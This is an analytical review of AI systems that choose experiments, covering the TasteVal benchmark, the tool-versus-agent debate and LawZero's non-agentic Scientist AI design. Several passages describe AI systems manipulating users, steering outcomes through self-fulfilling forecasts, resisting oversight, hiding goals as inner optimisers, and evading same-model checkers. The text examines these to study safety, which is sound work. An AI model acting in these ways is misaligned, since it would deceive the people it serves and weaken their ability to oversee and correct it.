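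Thorough exploration can be dangerous for the explorer as well. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concerns agents guaranteed to eventually behave as well as possible in any environment they meet. Such an agent must keep trying everything, so under fairly general assumptions, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, will eventually either happen or become impossible. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) has this guarantee. It stops seeking reward at times to go on exploratory "expeditions", and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. Orseau's agent can partly avoid the danger because it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. A research tool that could do this reliably would not need to perform an experiment to know what it would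 show.

### TasteVal

Current language models choose experiments without explicitly calculating anything like the formulas above. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A sample task, published but not used in the evaluation, is to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good-quality text as well as possible.

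The model under test, the Researcher, described experiments in words and interpreted the results. It couldn't write or run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, did both and reported back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8. Other AI models checked each description before the Coder saw it and each report before the Researcher saw it. The Researcher could watch an experiment's progress and cancel it. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

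Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two of them then attempted each task with the same Coder and limits, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

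The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123, including salary. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so most of the recent acceleration is in how quickly they reach a given result.

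The models still had some weaknesses. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time.

More deliberation may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

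Choosing experiments well includes skipping those whose results the experimenter can already predict, because they have almost no expected information gain. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit that random variation sets on accuracy.

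The Researcher is clearly an agent in the ordinary sense, because it pursues a score for days, keeps notes, spends a budget and abandons plans. Taking away its direct access to the code made little difference to its results. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. It may therefore be possible to restrict what a system that chooses experiments can do directly without making its choices worse. But the restriction improves safety less than it might seem to, because another machine carries out whatever passes the checks.

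In one variation, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Opus 5.0 and an older model, Opus 4.5, built their own test sets in almost every run. Nobody had listed that step for them, and it was useful only for what it made possible later. It was harmless and sensible here, but the same kind of reasoning gives an agent a use for a bigger budget.

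TasteVal doesn't measure how strongly the models pursue their goals, and its tasks are easier to score than most science. It also gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that choice. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Agreement with the next year's papers is an imperfect test, because a good idea may be one that nobody else had.

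### Where agency becomes substantial

How much agency experiment choice involves depends mainly on how far ahead the system plans and whether it can invent its own actions.

| | Chooses from a fixed menu | Invents its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranks one experiment at a time** | Very low: a table of tests for a doctor | Low to moderate: a model that proposes the next experiment in its own words |
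| **Plans a long series** | Low: Adam and MEED | High: TasteVal's Researcher, and more so an agent in charge of a laboratory |

Chai and Railton's claim that inquiry is a form of agency is true of the whole table, but a system in the top left corner has very little agency to worry about. It is scored only on the next result, and people have approved every option in advance. TASTE, a test from Anthropic, requires a similar one-off judgement. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to say which one experienced researchers would prefer.

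Long-range planning alone doesn't add much agency, as Adam shows. A planner that chooses from a fixed menu can't acquire a second laboratory unless the menu includes a way to do so. Designers can also price every item on the menu beforehand, as Adam's did with its nine chemicals, but they can't price an action that nobody has thought of yet. A model that invents actions may therefore suggest something dangerous even if it proposes only one experiment, like the operation in the doctor's example. But if it plans no further than the experiment's result, it has no reason to protect its future or gather resources.

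Agency becomes substantial when a system both plans and improvises. It then values steps for what they allow later, and it can find steps that nobody listed. It might also try to influence the people who can delay or stop its work. The novelty of a system's science is a poor guide to its agency. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 final submissions and found none with a component that was entirely new to the literature, even though the models had been planning and improvising for days.

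The length of a project is also a poor guide to whether a system is an agent. A system could choose experiments for ten years and remain a one-step ranker, provided that each choice depended only on what the next result would teach. If an explicit formula scores the experiments, perhaps in separate code outside the model, anyone can check whether the score includes anything beyond the next result. A language model is harder to check because, even when a user asks only for the next experiment, its choice may depend on what it could do afterwards, and its answer may not show this.

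## Can research be divided among tools with no overall goal?

If a program only ranks options for the next experiment, someone else has to do the planning. Perhaps a whole research project could work this way, with many limited programs each doing one job and people deciding what happens between jobs. People were already arguing about whether advanced AI could remain a set of tools in 2012, long before language models could do research.

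### The map service

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He suggested a better model, Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following it.

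In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, which finds the action that would do most to increase some quantity. A tool shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. In most software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the acting. If a tool needed more data, it could report which data and why, and people could collect them. People might stop reviewing some kinds of request, one field at a time, once experience showed that this was safe.

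In the full text of the objection, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky also responds to Yudkowsky's earlier claim that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, since it must choose what to learn and pick one answer from a vast number. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software already does powerful searches without acting on the results.

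Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argues that showing someone a plan is much easier to describe in English than to program. The program must work out what the user wants, predict what actions would cause, search a huge number of plans, and explain the one it picks. Karnofsky's sketch doesn't explain how it would do any of these. Even the explanation is hard to produce. A chess computer's real reason for a move, for example, may be a tree of billions of positions. If the program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

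Designers could score the program on whether people understand its plans, but the program would then be selecting plans for their effects on people's minds. Yudkowsky gives an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then die by suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

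Later progress partly supports Karnofsky's point about the protein example. Researchers can now use AlphaFold to check how the protein would fold, and AlphaFold does not have the goal of advancing the first program's plan. But it can't establish that the protein cures cancer, so people would still have to run experiments.

### The pull towards agents

*Tools want to become agents* argues against keeping AI as a tool. Suppose someone asks a planning program for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the program itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to put the program in charge. The program could recommend this without any deception, and the owner could refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

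Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, argues that many owners won't refuse. One reason is speed. If people's decisions take up a share h of a project's time, and machines do everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is one half, the project can go at most twice as fast, however good the machines become. The thirtyfold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen have in mind would leave people less than a thirtieth of the project's original time for all their decisions.

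The time people take to make decisions matters more when the other steps are fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug needs 100 weeks of design, 300 weeks of trials and 10 weeks of human decisions. If AI cuts the design work to one week, the project takes 311 weeks, and removing people would only reduce that to 301. Mathematics has no trials, so with the same figures, removing people would cut the total from 11 weeks to one. The temptation to remove people should therefore be strongest in fields where results come quickly.

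People may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which players could consult programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a catalyst fails somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a chemist wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand experiments, while testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern finds similar gains when a neural network chooses which parts of an input to study, how long to compute and which examples to train on.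 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, became a strong Go player by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

These examples show that making choices helps, but most of the choices are very limited. The rule for testing the catalyst is one line of arithmetic that sets only the next temperature, and a person could carry out every test. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine is also far more limited than one that controls a laboratory.

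Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act. It also covers only performance, so a laboratory can't use it to decide whether the extra performance is worth the extra risk.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people wrongly picture advanced AI as a single mind because human minds are the only high-level intelligence they know. AI safety researchers try to avoid this by describing a rational agent with no human feelings or values, but that model began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. Researchers removed the feelings and values but kept the role that a mind plays in a person, which is to guide decisions.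 By this argument, even AIXI, which thinks nothing like a human, has a role modelled on that of a human mind.

Software, unlike animals, doesn't have to exist continuously, learn from its own experience or act in the world. A company can collect data from thousands of self-driving cars, train a better driving program in one place and copy it to every car, so no car needs to learn by itself. Drexler points out that learning and competence are closely linked in people, but that AI developers routinely separate them.

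This is a useful correction, but the human origin of the rational-agent model doesn't make it wrong about machines. Barnett and Gillen base their conclusion on what hard tasks require, so their argument doesn't depend on facts about people.

Drexler's alternative begins with the many jobs that make up AI research, such as inventing training algorithms, writing tests, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate each job, it can automate them all, and progress in one will supply better tools for the others. AI technology would then improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself or trying to become more intelligent.

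Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, a collection of programs that can together perform any task, including building programs for new tasks. Some of these programs might be agents with limited jobs. The system could also produce a self-improving agent, but it could work without one.

Instrumental subgoals, such as gaining money or staying switched on, would not help most services do their tasks. A translation program handles one passage and stops, and neither subgoal would improve the translation, however much the program knows about the world. Drexler also expects developers seeking efficiency to remove abilities a task doesn't need.

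Drexler also answers the worry that a planning program would manipulate its users. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, and plan B is worth 8. The client has a 50% chance of following A but a 90% chance of following B, because B sounds more attractive. A program that maximises expected results scores them at 5 and 7.2, and recommends B. It could also raise A's score by exaggerating A's benefits. Drexler would have the program score each plan by what it is worth *if the client follows it*. A then scores 10 and B scores 8, so the program recommends A, and making either plan sound more attractive doesn't change its score.

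The method has a gap, because a program's description of a plan can affect both whether people accept it and how they carry it out. A program might still gain by exaggerating a danger to make the staff more careful. Drexler himself warns that if companies compete for customers, the most popular advisers may be the ones that manipulate people best.

### Dividing up the design of a drug

An often-discussed danger is that an AI with the single instruction to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system so broad a task. He doesn't follow a particular drug from beginning to end, but his accounts of engineering design and medical research suggest a division like this:

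| Stage | What the programs receive | What they pass on | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Data on diseases, costs and existing treatments | Several options, with their risks | A funder chooses the disease and the budget |
| Requirements | The chosen aim, in ordinary language | A target protein, a dose range and limits on side effects | Scientists correct and approve the list |
| Design | The approved requirements | Candidate molecules | Nowhere, within a fixed computing budget |
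| Screening | The molecules, without the designer's arguments for them | Predicted benefits and harms, from several competing programs | Chemists choose which molecules to make |
| Laboratory tests | The chosen molecules and an approved procedure | Measurements | Staff approve any animal experiments |
| Trials | The laboratory results | A proposed trial plan, then an analysis of the results | Regulators, doctors and patients can each refuse |

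The design program is given a list of requirements to meet, but not the aim of curing anyone. If its best molecule damages the livers of laboratory animals, toxicologists look for the cause, a scientist adds a requirement to the list, and the design program runs again. Barnett and Gillen say that a system doing hard research must notice unforeseen obstacles and find ways around them. In this project, people do that with help from the programs. This division of work keeps the research goal with people, but it also requires them to deal with every surprise.

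That arrangement depends on people understanding what passes between the stages. Gwern warns that people lose the ability to check a system once they are used to accepting its answers, like drivers who follow their satellite navigation without thinking. A scientist who approves hundreds of changes a week may be deciding very little. Drexler suggests using AI to predict which proposals people would object to, so that they can concentrate on those. This would save time, but scientists might miss objectionable proposals that the AI failed to flag.

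Drexler doesn't think competition will force people to hand the most important decisions to AI. A one-second delay can be ruinous in missile defence or on a stock exchange, but strategic choices usually allow more time, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. People have time to consider such options when deciding which disease to study or whether to approve a human trial, but not when choosing each of ten thousand laboratory measurements, so they will probably hand over the choice of measurements first.

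### Tasks that won't divide

Ngo had several conversations with Drexler and remained unconvinced. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

His own essay was an example of a task that doesn't split cleanly. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing. He couldn't see how one program could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. Similarly, in drug research, a chemist may connect an odd smell in one experiment with a failed trial years earlier, but a list of requirements would include neither.

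Ngo accepts that an AI system may have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify the parts, or at least understand what passes between them. Networks that learn a whole task at once often do better than systems whose stages people designed, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all and can quickly learn new jobs.

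Something would also have to coordinate the services. If a new problem requires forty programs in an unusual combination, a program that can choose and direct them must know a great deal about the world and plan far ahead. It might be an agent that uses all the other services as tools. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well. Their disagreement would then be about whether such a system could keep up with an undivided one.

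People coordinate the drug project, but Ngo expects pressure to replace them too. A company's owners have little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out. They may then give the combined system an unlimited aim, such as maximising the company's share value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

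### A goal that belongs to no part

A system might also come to pursue an outcome without a coordinator. Suppose a drug company keeps whichever version of each program has led to more approved drugs. It would keep a screening program that slightly underestimates liver damage, because that program sends more molecules forward. It would also keep a planning program that picks trial patients who are unusually likely to respond. Neither program contains any representation of approval, and each does only its own job. Yet the whole system becomes better and better at getting drugs approved, even when they are bad for patients.

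This system as a whole could score high for seeking approval on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, even though someone examining each program separately might find nothing alarming. Drexler recognises this possibility, writing that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that evolutionary pressure could produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He expects a large network of services to have general tendencies towards survival and gaining resources, as the world economy does, but compares these to a plant's growth towards light.

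The comparison is partly reassuring, because if the drug company discovers the problem and changes how it selects programs, none of the programs will plan a way around the change. But such tendencies can still do a lot of harm, and testing each part separately won't reveal them. Drexler doesn't claim to have solved the problem. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

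### Keeping the person inside the loop

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus, proposes a closer partnership between people and models, in which a person supplies the aims, judgement and long-term direction while a language model supplies breadth and variety. Kees and Janus wanted faster research on AI safety, but worried that building automated researchers would mean building dangerous agents. One interface, Loom, displays many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user follows the promising branches, edits them and abandons the rest.

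This partly answers Ngo's point about his essay, since the overall impression stays in one person's head and nobody has to write it down for another program. It may especially suit the early stages of research, when the researcher is still working out what the question is. But the person has to read and choose constantly, so by Gwern's arithmetic the gain in speed is small. Someone who spends months choosing among a model's suggestions may also gradually adopt the model's framing of the problem.

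### How the predictions have turned out

By 2026, agents had become the usual form of AI research system, as Gwern expected. OpenAI's mathematical agents and the models in TasteVal worked toward a target for hours or days without a person approving each step. Their most striking successes were in mathematics and computing, where people would otherwise have been one of the slowest parts of the process.

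Gwern's claim about learning has a more mixed record. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved reasoning in models, but models get much of their general knowledge from pretraining, in which they don't choose their data or actions. Gwern later noted how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. A system can therefore acquire an agent's abilities through training that looks much more like a tool's.

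Drexler was least accurate about specialisation. He wrote that an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's path, but people now use the same general models to translate, write code and design experiments. His own report included an early sign of this, a Google network trained on 12 language pairs that came close to the best single-pair networks and was no larger than one of them. Tasks could already share abilities with little loss of performance, as Ngo's argument would predict.

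Drexler's predictions about how people would organise the work were more accurate. Developers still train models centrally and release fixed versions, and OpenAI could move its agents to a newer version in the middle of a project without any agent having to rewrite itself. Developers also still use separate roles, which didn't make the results noticeably worse in TasteVal. AlphaFold remains a specialised tool that a more general system can call on.

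The tools often have separate roles but overlapping abilities, which changes how dividing the work affects safety. Drexler's translation program couldn't take over a laboratory because it wouldn't know how. A general model assigned to screen molecules may know a good deal about laboratories, budgets and persuasion, so only its instructions, its permissions and whatever preferences training gave it keep it to its task.

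Checks are also weaker when the checker runs on the same model as the system it checks. Drexler argued that programs with different training, information and roles would find it hard to conspire, because any one of them could expose the others. A checker that shares a model with the system is less independent than that. Using a model from another company may not help much, because in the hypothesis experiment that Bisht and colleagues describe, different companies' models gave answers almost as similar as one model's repeated answers. The proof checker Lean is much more independent, since it wasn't trained on the texts that the models were, but for a new drug the closest equivalent is a trial in patients.

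## Can a system be trained to predict without acquiring goals?

A general model used to screen molecules may have preferences that nobody meant to give it. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, wants to train a model called Scientist AI that has no preferences about what happens in the world. Scientists would ask it questions, and it would also check what other AI systems propose to do. This is the most developed proposal so far for an AI that can do research without being an agent.

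### Oracles

The idea comes from the "oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper examines several ways to control one, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People act on the answers they get, so an oracle with a goal could choose answers that advance it. Even a harmless-sounding goal could cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an oracle whose goal was the long-run accuracy of its predictions would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

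*Oracle AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, gives an older argument that every oracle has a goal. For any question there are many possible beliefs and only a few correct ones, so a system that ends up with correct beliefs must have selected them, which is a kind of optimisation. That seems right, but a system can make a belief match the world by changing either the belief or the world. LawZero's design is meant to make training reward only changes to the belief.

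Earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence once it existed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how to train a system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. It gives requirements and proofs, but leaves the detailed algorithms for later.

### Separating claims from facts

A language model learns from sentences much as people wrote them, whether they are true, false or sarcastic. LawZero would first rewrite the data so that every record is one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation someone has run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates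 upwards becomes a record that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Similarly, "Hello!" becomes a statement that somebody said hello.

This separates two questions that ordinary text prediction runs together: what would someone say, and is it true? Suppose a new solvent has a 50% chance of being safe. Its manufacturer would call it safe 95% of the time if it was, and 80% of the time if it wasn't. The probability that the manufacturer will call it safe is therefore

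0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875

or about 88%. But once the manufacturer has said so, the probability that the solvent really is safe is only 0.475/0.875, or 54%. A model that imitates the manufacturer will sound confident, while one that explains the manufacturer's statement will remain unsure.

Outside science and mathematics, few records state facts directly, so the system needs another way to learn facts. Bengio and colleagues require it to consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation whenever a source makes a claim. They expect true claims to be good explanations because one fact can account for many reports. For example, if a solvent is toxic, that explains hospital records, a failed animal trial and workers' complaints.

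But a popular myth can also explain many reports if most of the sources copied it from the same textbook. The system would have to work out who copied whom, which is hard even for historians. Bengio and colleagues treat the advantage of factual explanations as an assumption that needs testing. They also say the method is not guaranteed to find the truth about morality.

The rewriting is also meant to keep human drives out of the model. If a person in a story begs not to die, the Predictor should treat the plea as evidence about that person rather than as speech to imitate.

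### How the system answers a question

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the whole rewritten dataset and a prior favouring simple theories. Because nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, training reduces a measure of the Predictor's disagreement with it. This measure reaches zero only if every answer matches the posterior. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

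Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, in the limited sense that its answers don't depend on the effects they will have. It can still be wrong, for instance if the data are poor.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might matter to the question. Suppose someone asks whether a drug will damage the liver, and the Explainer suggests that the body may convert the drug into a certain by-product. The Predictor gives this a 30% chance. It puts the risk of damage at 60% if the by-product forms and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk is

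0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215

or about 22%. In practice, the system would average over several sets of such causes. Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor's immediate answer to intuition and the Explainer's contribution to slow, deliberate reasoning. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statement might be a sketch of a proof, which could justify much more confidence than a first impression.

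Finally, a scaffold controls what happens to the answer. It includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the chance of a specified harm. The guardrail measures this increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). With a limit of 1, it would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, a log-odds increase of 1.12, but release one that raised it from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70.

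The same arrangement can supervise an agent. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding program compares the forecast with fixed safety limits. The program can then let the agent proceed, ask for human approval or switch to a safer alternative.

### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training must never reward a prediction for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with training an assistant to please people, where the model has to account for the effects of its own words and may learn flattery or worse.

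The Predictor may forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and developers may penalise it when these forecasts differ from the posterior. They may not prefer one version of the Predictor because its answers led to better results or because its forecasts later came true. Suppose two versions forecast share prices, and investors trust one so much that their trading moves prices to match its forecasts. Choosing the version with the smaller error after release would favour the one that moved the market. Developers must therefore choose between versions using the original, fixed data. They can add later observations to the data for a future model, but only as ordinary records.

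Bengio and colleagues formalize this by imagining a reshuffling that leaves the past unchanged and swaps future events that have equal probability under the prior. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart exactly the same.

One of their examples shows why accuracy is not enough. A marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and the published forecast affects the move. If the Predictor forecasts a chance of a step to the right anywhere between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 using only accurate forecasts, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of that point and 25% whenever it was to the right.

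A consequence-invariant Predictor could not do this. Its prior does not distinguish left from right, so it must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways and forecast 50% when the marker is at zero. It could still keep pulling the marker back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, and a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

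The rule applies to the organisation as well as the program, so it is stricter than it may seem. A company that kept whichever version of the Predictor brought in the most customers would be selecting for consequences, even if every training run obeyed the rule. A commercial laboratory would find such selection hard to avoid.

### The safety bound

Training is partly random, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To calculate the risk, someone first has to specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. The main result is

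probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

and it applies at every step of training.

R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. If we sort all the Predictors that random starting weights could produce into narrow bands by their overall disagreement with the Bayesian posterior, R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction of any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band.

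If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion, which is reassuring. If C_bad is ten trillion instead, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher than 1.

C_bad could conceivably be huge, because training is designed to find rare networks. Random weights almost never produce a network that can predict protein shapes, yet training finds one by using the score to identify which changes are improvements. Sorting Predictors into bands is meant to deal with this. C_bad counts only a tendency to favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones that are equally accurate, so training can make Predictors far more accurate without increasing it. Bengio and colleagues expect this tendency to be small, since no part of the score indicates which Predictors are dangerous. The theorem assumes this conclusion,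 which rests on an argument about what training is likely to do. Once C_bad has a limit, the rest is a few lines of algebra, though nobody can calculate either number in practice.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

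0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

This example is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example's result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Neural networks apply what they learn from one case to similar cases, so their mistakes tend to come in groups. If one Predictor in a hundred had a general blind spot for harm that builds up slowly, it might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. R_shell would then be at least 1%, and a C_bad of only 100 would make the bound useless. Such a Predictor would be dangerous without having any goal. According to the paper's appendix, the bound weakens if harmful errors are among the ways Predictors commonly differ.

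LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because dangerous errors also reduce accuracy. But a Predictor could get the few questions that matter wrong, and its average score would barely drop. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight.

People who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result instead. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Even then, the system could be unsafe. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.5 would all pass a limit of 1, but if their effects add up, they would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues assume that the total stays within bounds, and say that developers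 must check this for each use.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can cause the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a public forecast puts the risk below 50%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because customers then rush to withdraw their money. Both 5% and 95% would be accurate forecasts. If the Predictor could pick one, its choice would largely determine whether the bank survived.

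In LawZero's design, the Predictor treats each possible announcement as an action by someone else and calculates what would follow. The scaffold, not the Predictor, then chooses an announcement that would still be correct after people had heard it. If there are several, it uses a written rule that people can inspect. For example, a rule that prefers the lowest risk of harm would select 5% here.

Sometimes any forecast the system could announce would be wrong. Suppose the government would rescue the bank if warned that it was likely to fail. A high forecast of failure would then prove too high because it would prompt a rescue, while a low one might prove too low because no rescue came. In that case, the scaffold could release the forecast with the smallest error.

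The 2025 proposal also suggests asking the Predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The forecast can't make itself come true in that imagined situation, so slanting it wouldn't make it more accurate. But people do see the answer in reality, and their reactions may make it inaccurate. A second copy of the system would check whether releasing the answer could do harm.

This is a good reply to the objection that accuracy itself gives the Predictor hidden influence. Choosing between 5% and 95% still affects whether the bank fails, but people can now see that choice and argue about it.

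### Goals that arise inside the network

Training might produce a network that contains its own goal-seeking process, even though nobody rewarded one. AI safety researchers call this process an inner optimiser. The network could answer ordinary questions well and give false answers only when they would best serve its goal.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that a theory with a hidden goal would have a lower prior probability, because including the goal makes the theory longer. They also argued that any computation spent on an elaborate plan would be unavailable for making predictions. The 2026 paper adds that an inner optimiser would have to make coordinated errors about harm, and so would be among the rare Predictors that R_shell counts.

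The simplicity argument may be weaker than it looks. A good Predictor has to model scheming people and machines to forecast what they will do, so it already needs most of the machinery for planning. Using that machinery for its own plans might not take many more bits. Separately, the simplicity penalty applies to theories about the world, not to the network that approximates them, so the network's weights could contain something that is absent from all its stated theories.

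Bengio and colleagues have a better answer when the evidence does suggest a hidden schemer. An honest Predictor would include the schemer among its explanations and report a higher risk of harm, making the guardrail more cautious.

### Knowledge the model does not report

A model may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Paul Christiano and others posed this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. During training, people can check a model's answers only where they know the truth, so the model might learn to give the answer people would believe instead of the correct one.

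LawZero's response is partly to ask "is X true?" instead of "what would an expert say about X?", and partly to use the Explainer. The Explainer's statements affect the final probability, and training penalises statements that don't fit together, which discourages the system from inventing a reassuring explanation. By contrast, when a chatbot explains itself afterwards, as Claude did with its sum, the explanation doesn't have to match the calculation. But the Predictor can also answer immediately without using the Explainer, and those answers come without this evidence of how they were reached.

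Bengio and colleagues admit that they have only partly solved the problem, because the network may represent things that it can't express in words. They aim only to avoid confident falsehoods. For example, they would count it as a failure if the Predictor gave an answer more than 95% probability when the posterior gave it less than 90%. They prove that the share of questions with such failures falls towards zero as training continues, provided that the Predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people actually ask. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio expresses the hope that the system won't lie, even if it withholds some of its knowledge.

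Even a small share of failures could include the questions that matter most, because new research deals with situations unlike those in the data. The paper itself compares the remaining errors to well-established theories that failed when experimenters tested them under new conditions.

### Tools and experiments

A system that can't look anything up or test its ideas won't be much use in research, so Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold search, run code and do similar work. The Predictor would receive the results as extra context for the current question, after they had been rewritten in the same way as the training data. If a learned program chooses which tools to use, developers should reward it for bringing the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior, not for any effect on the world.

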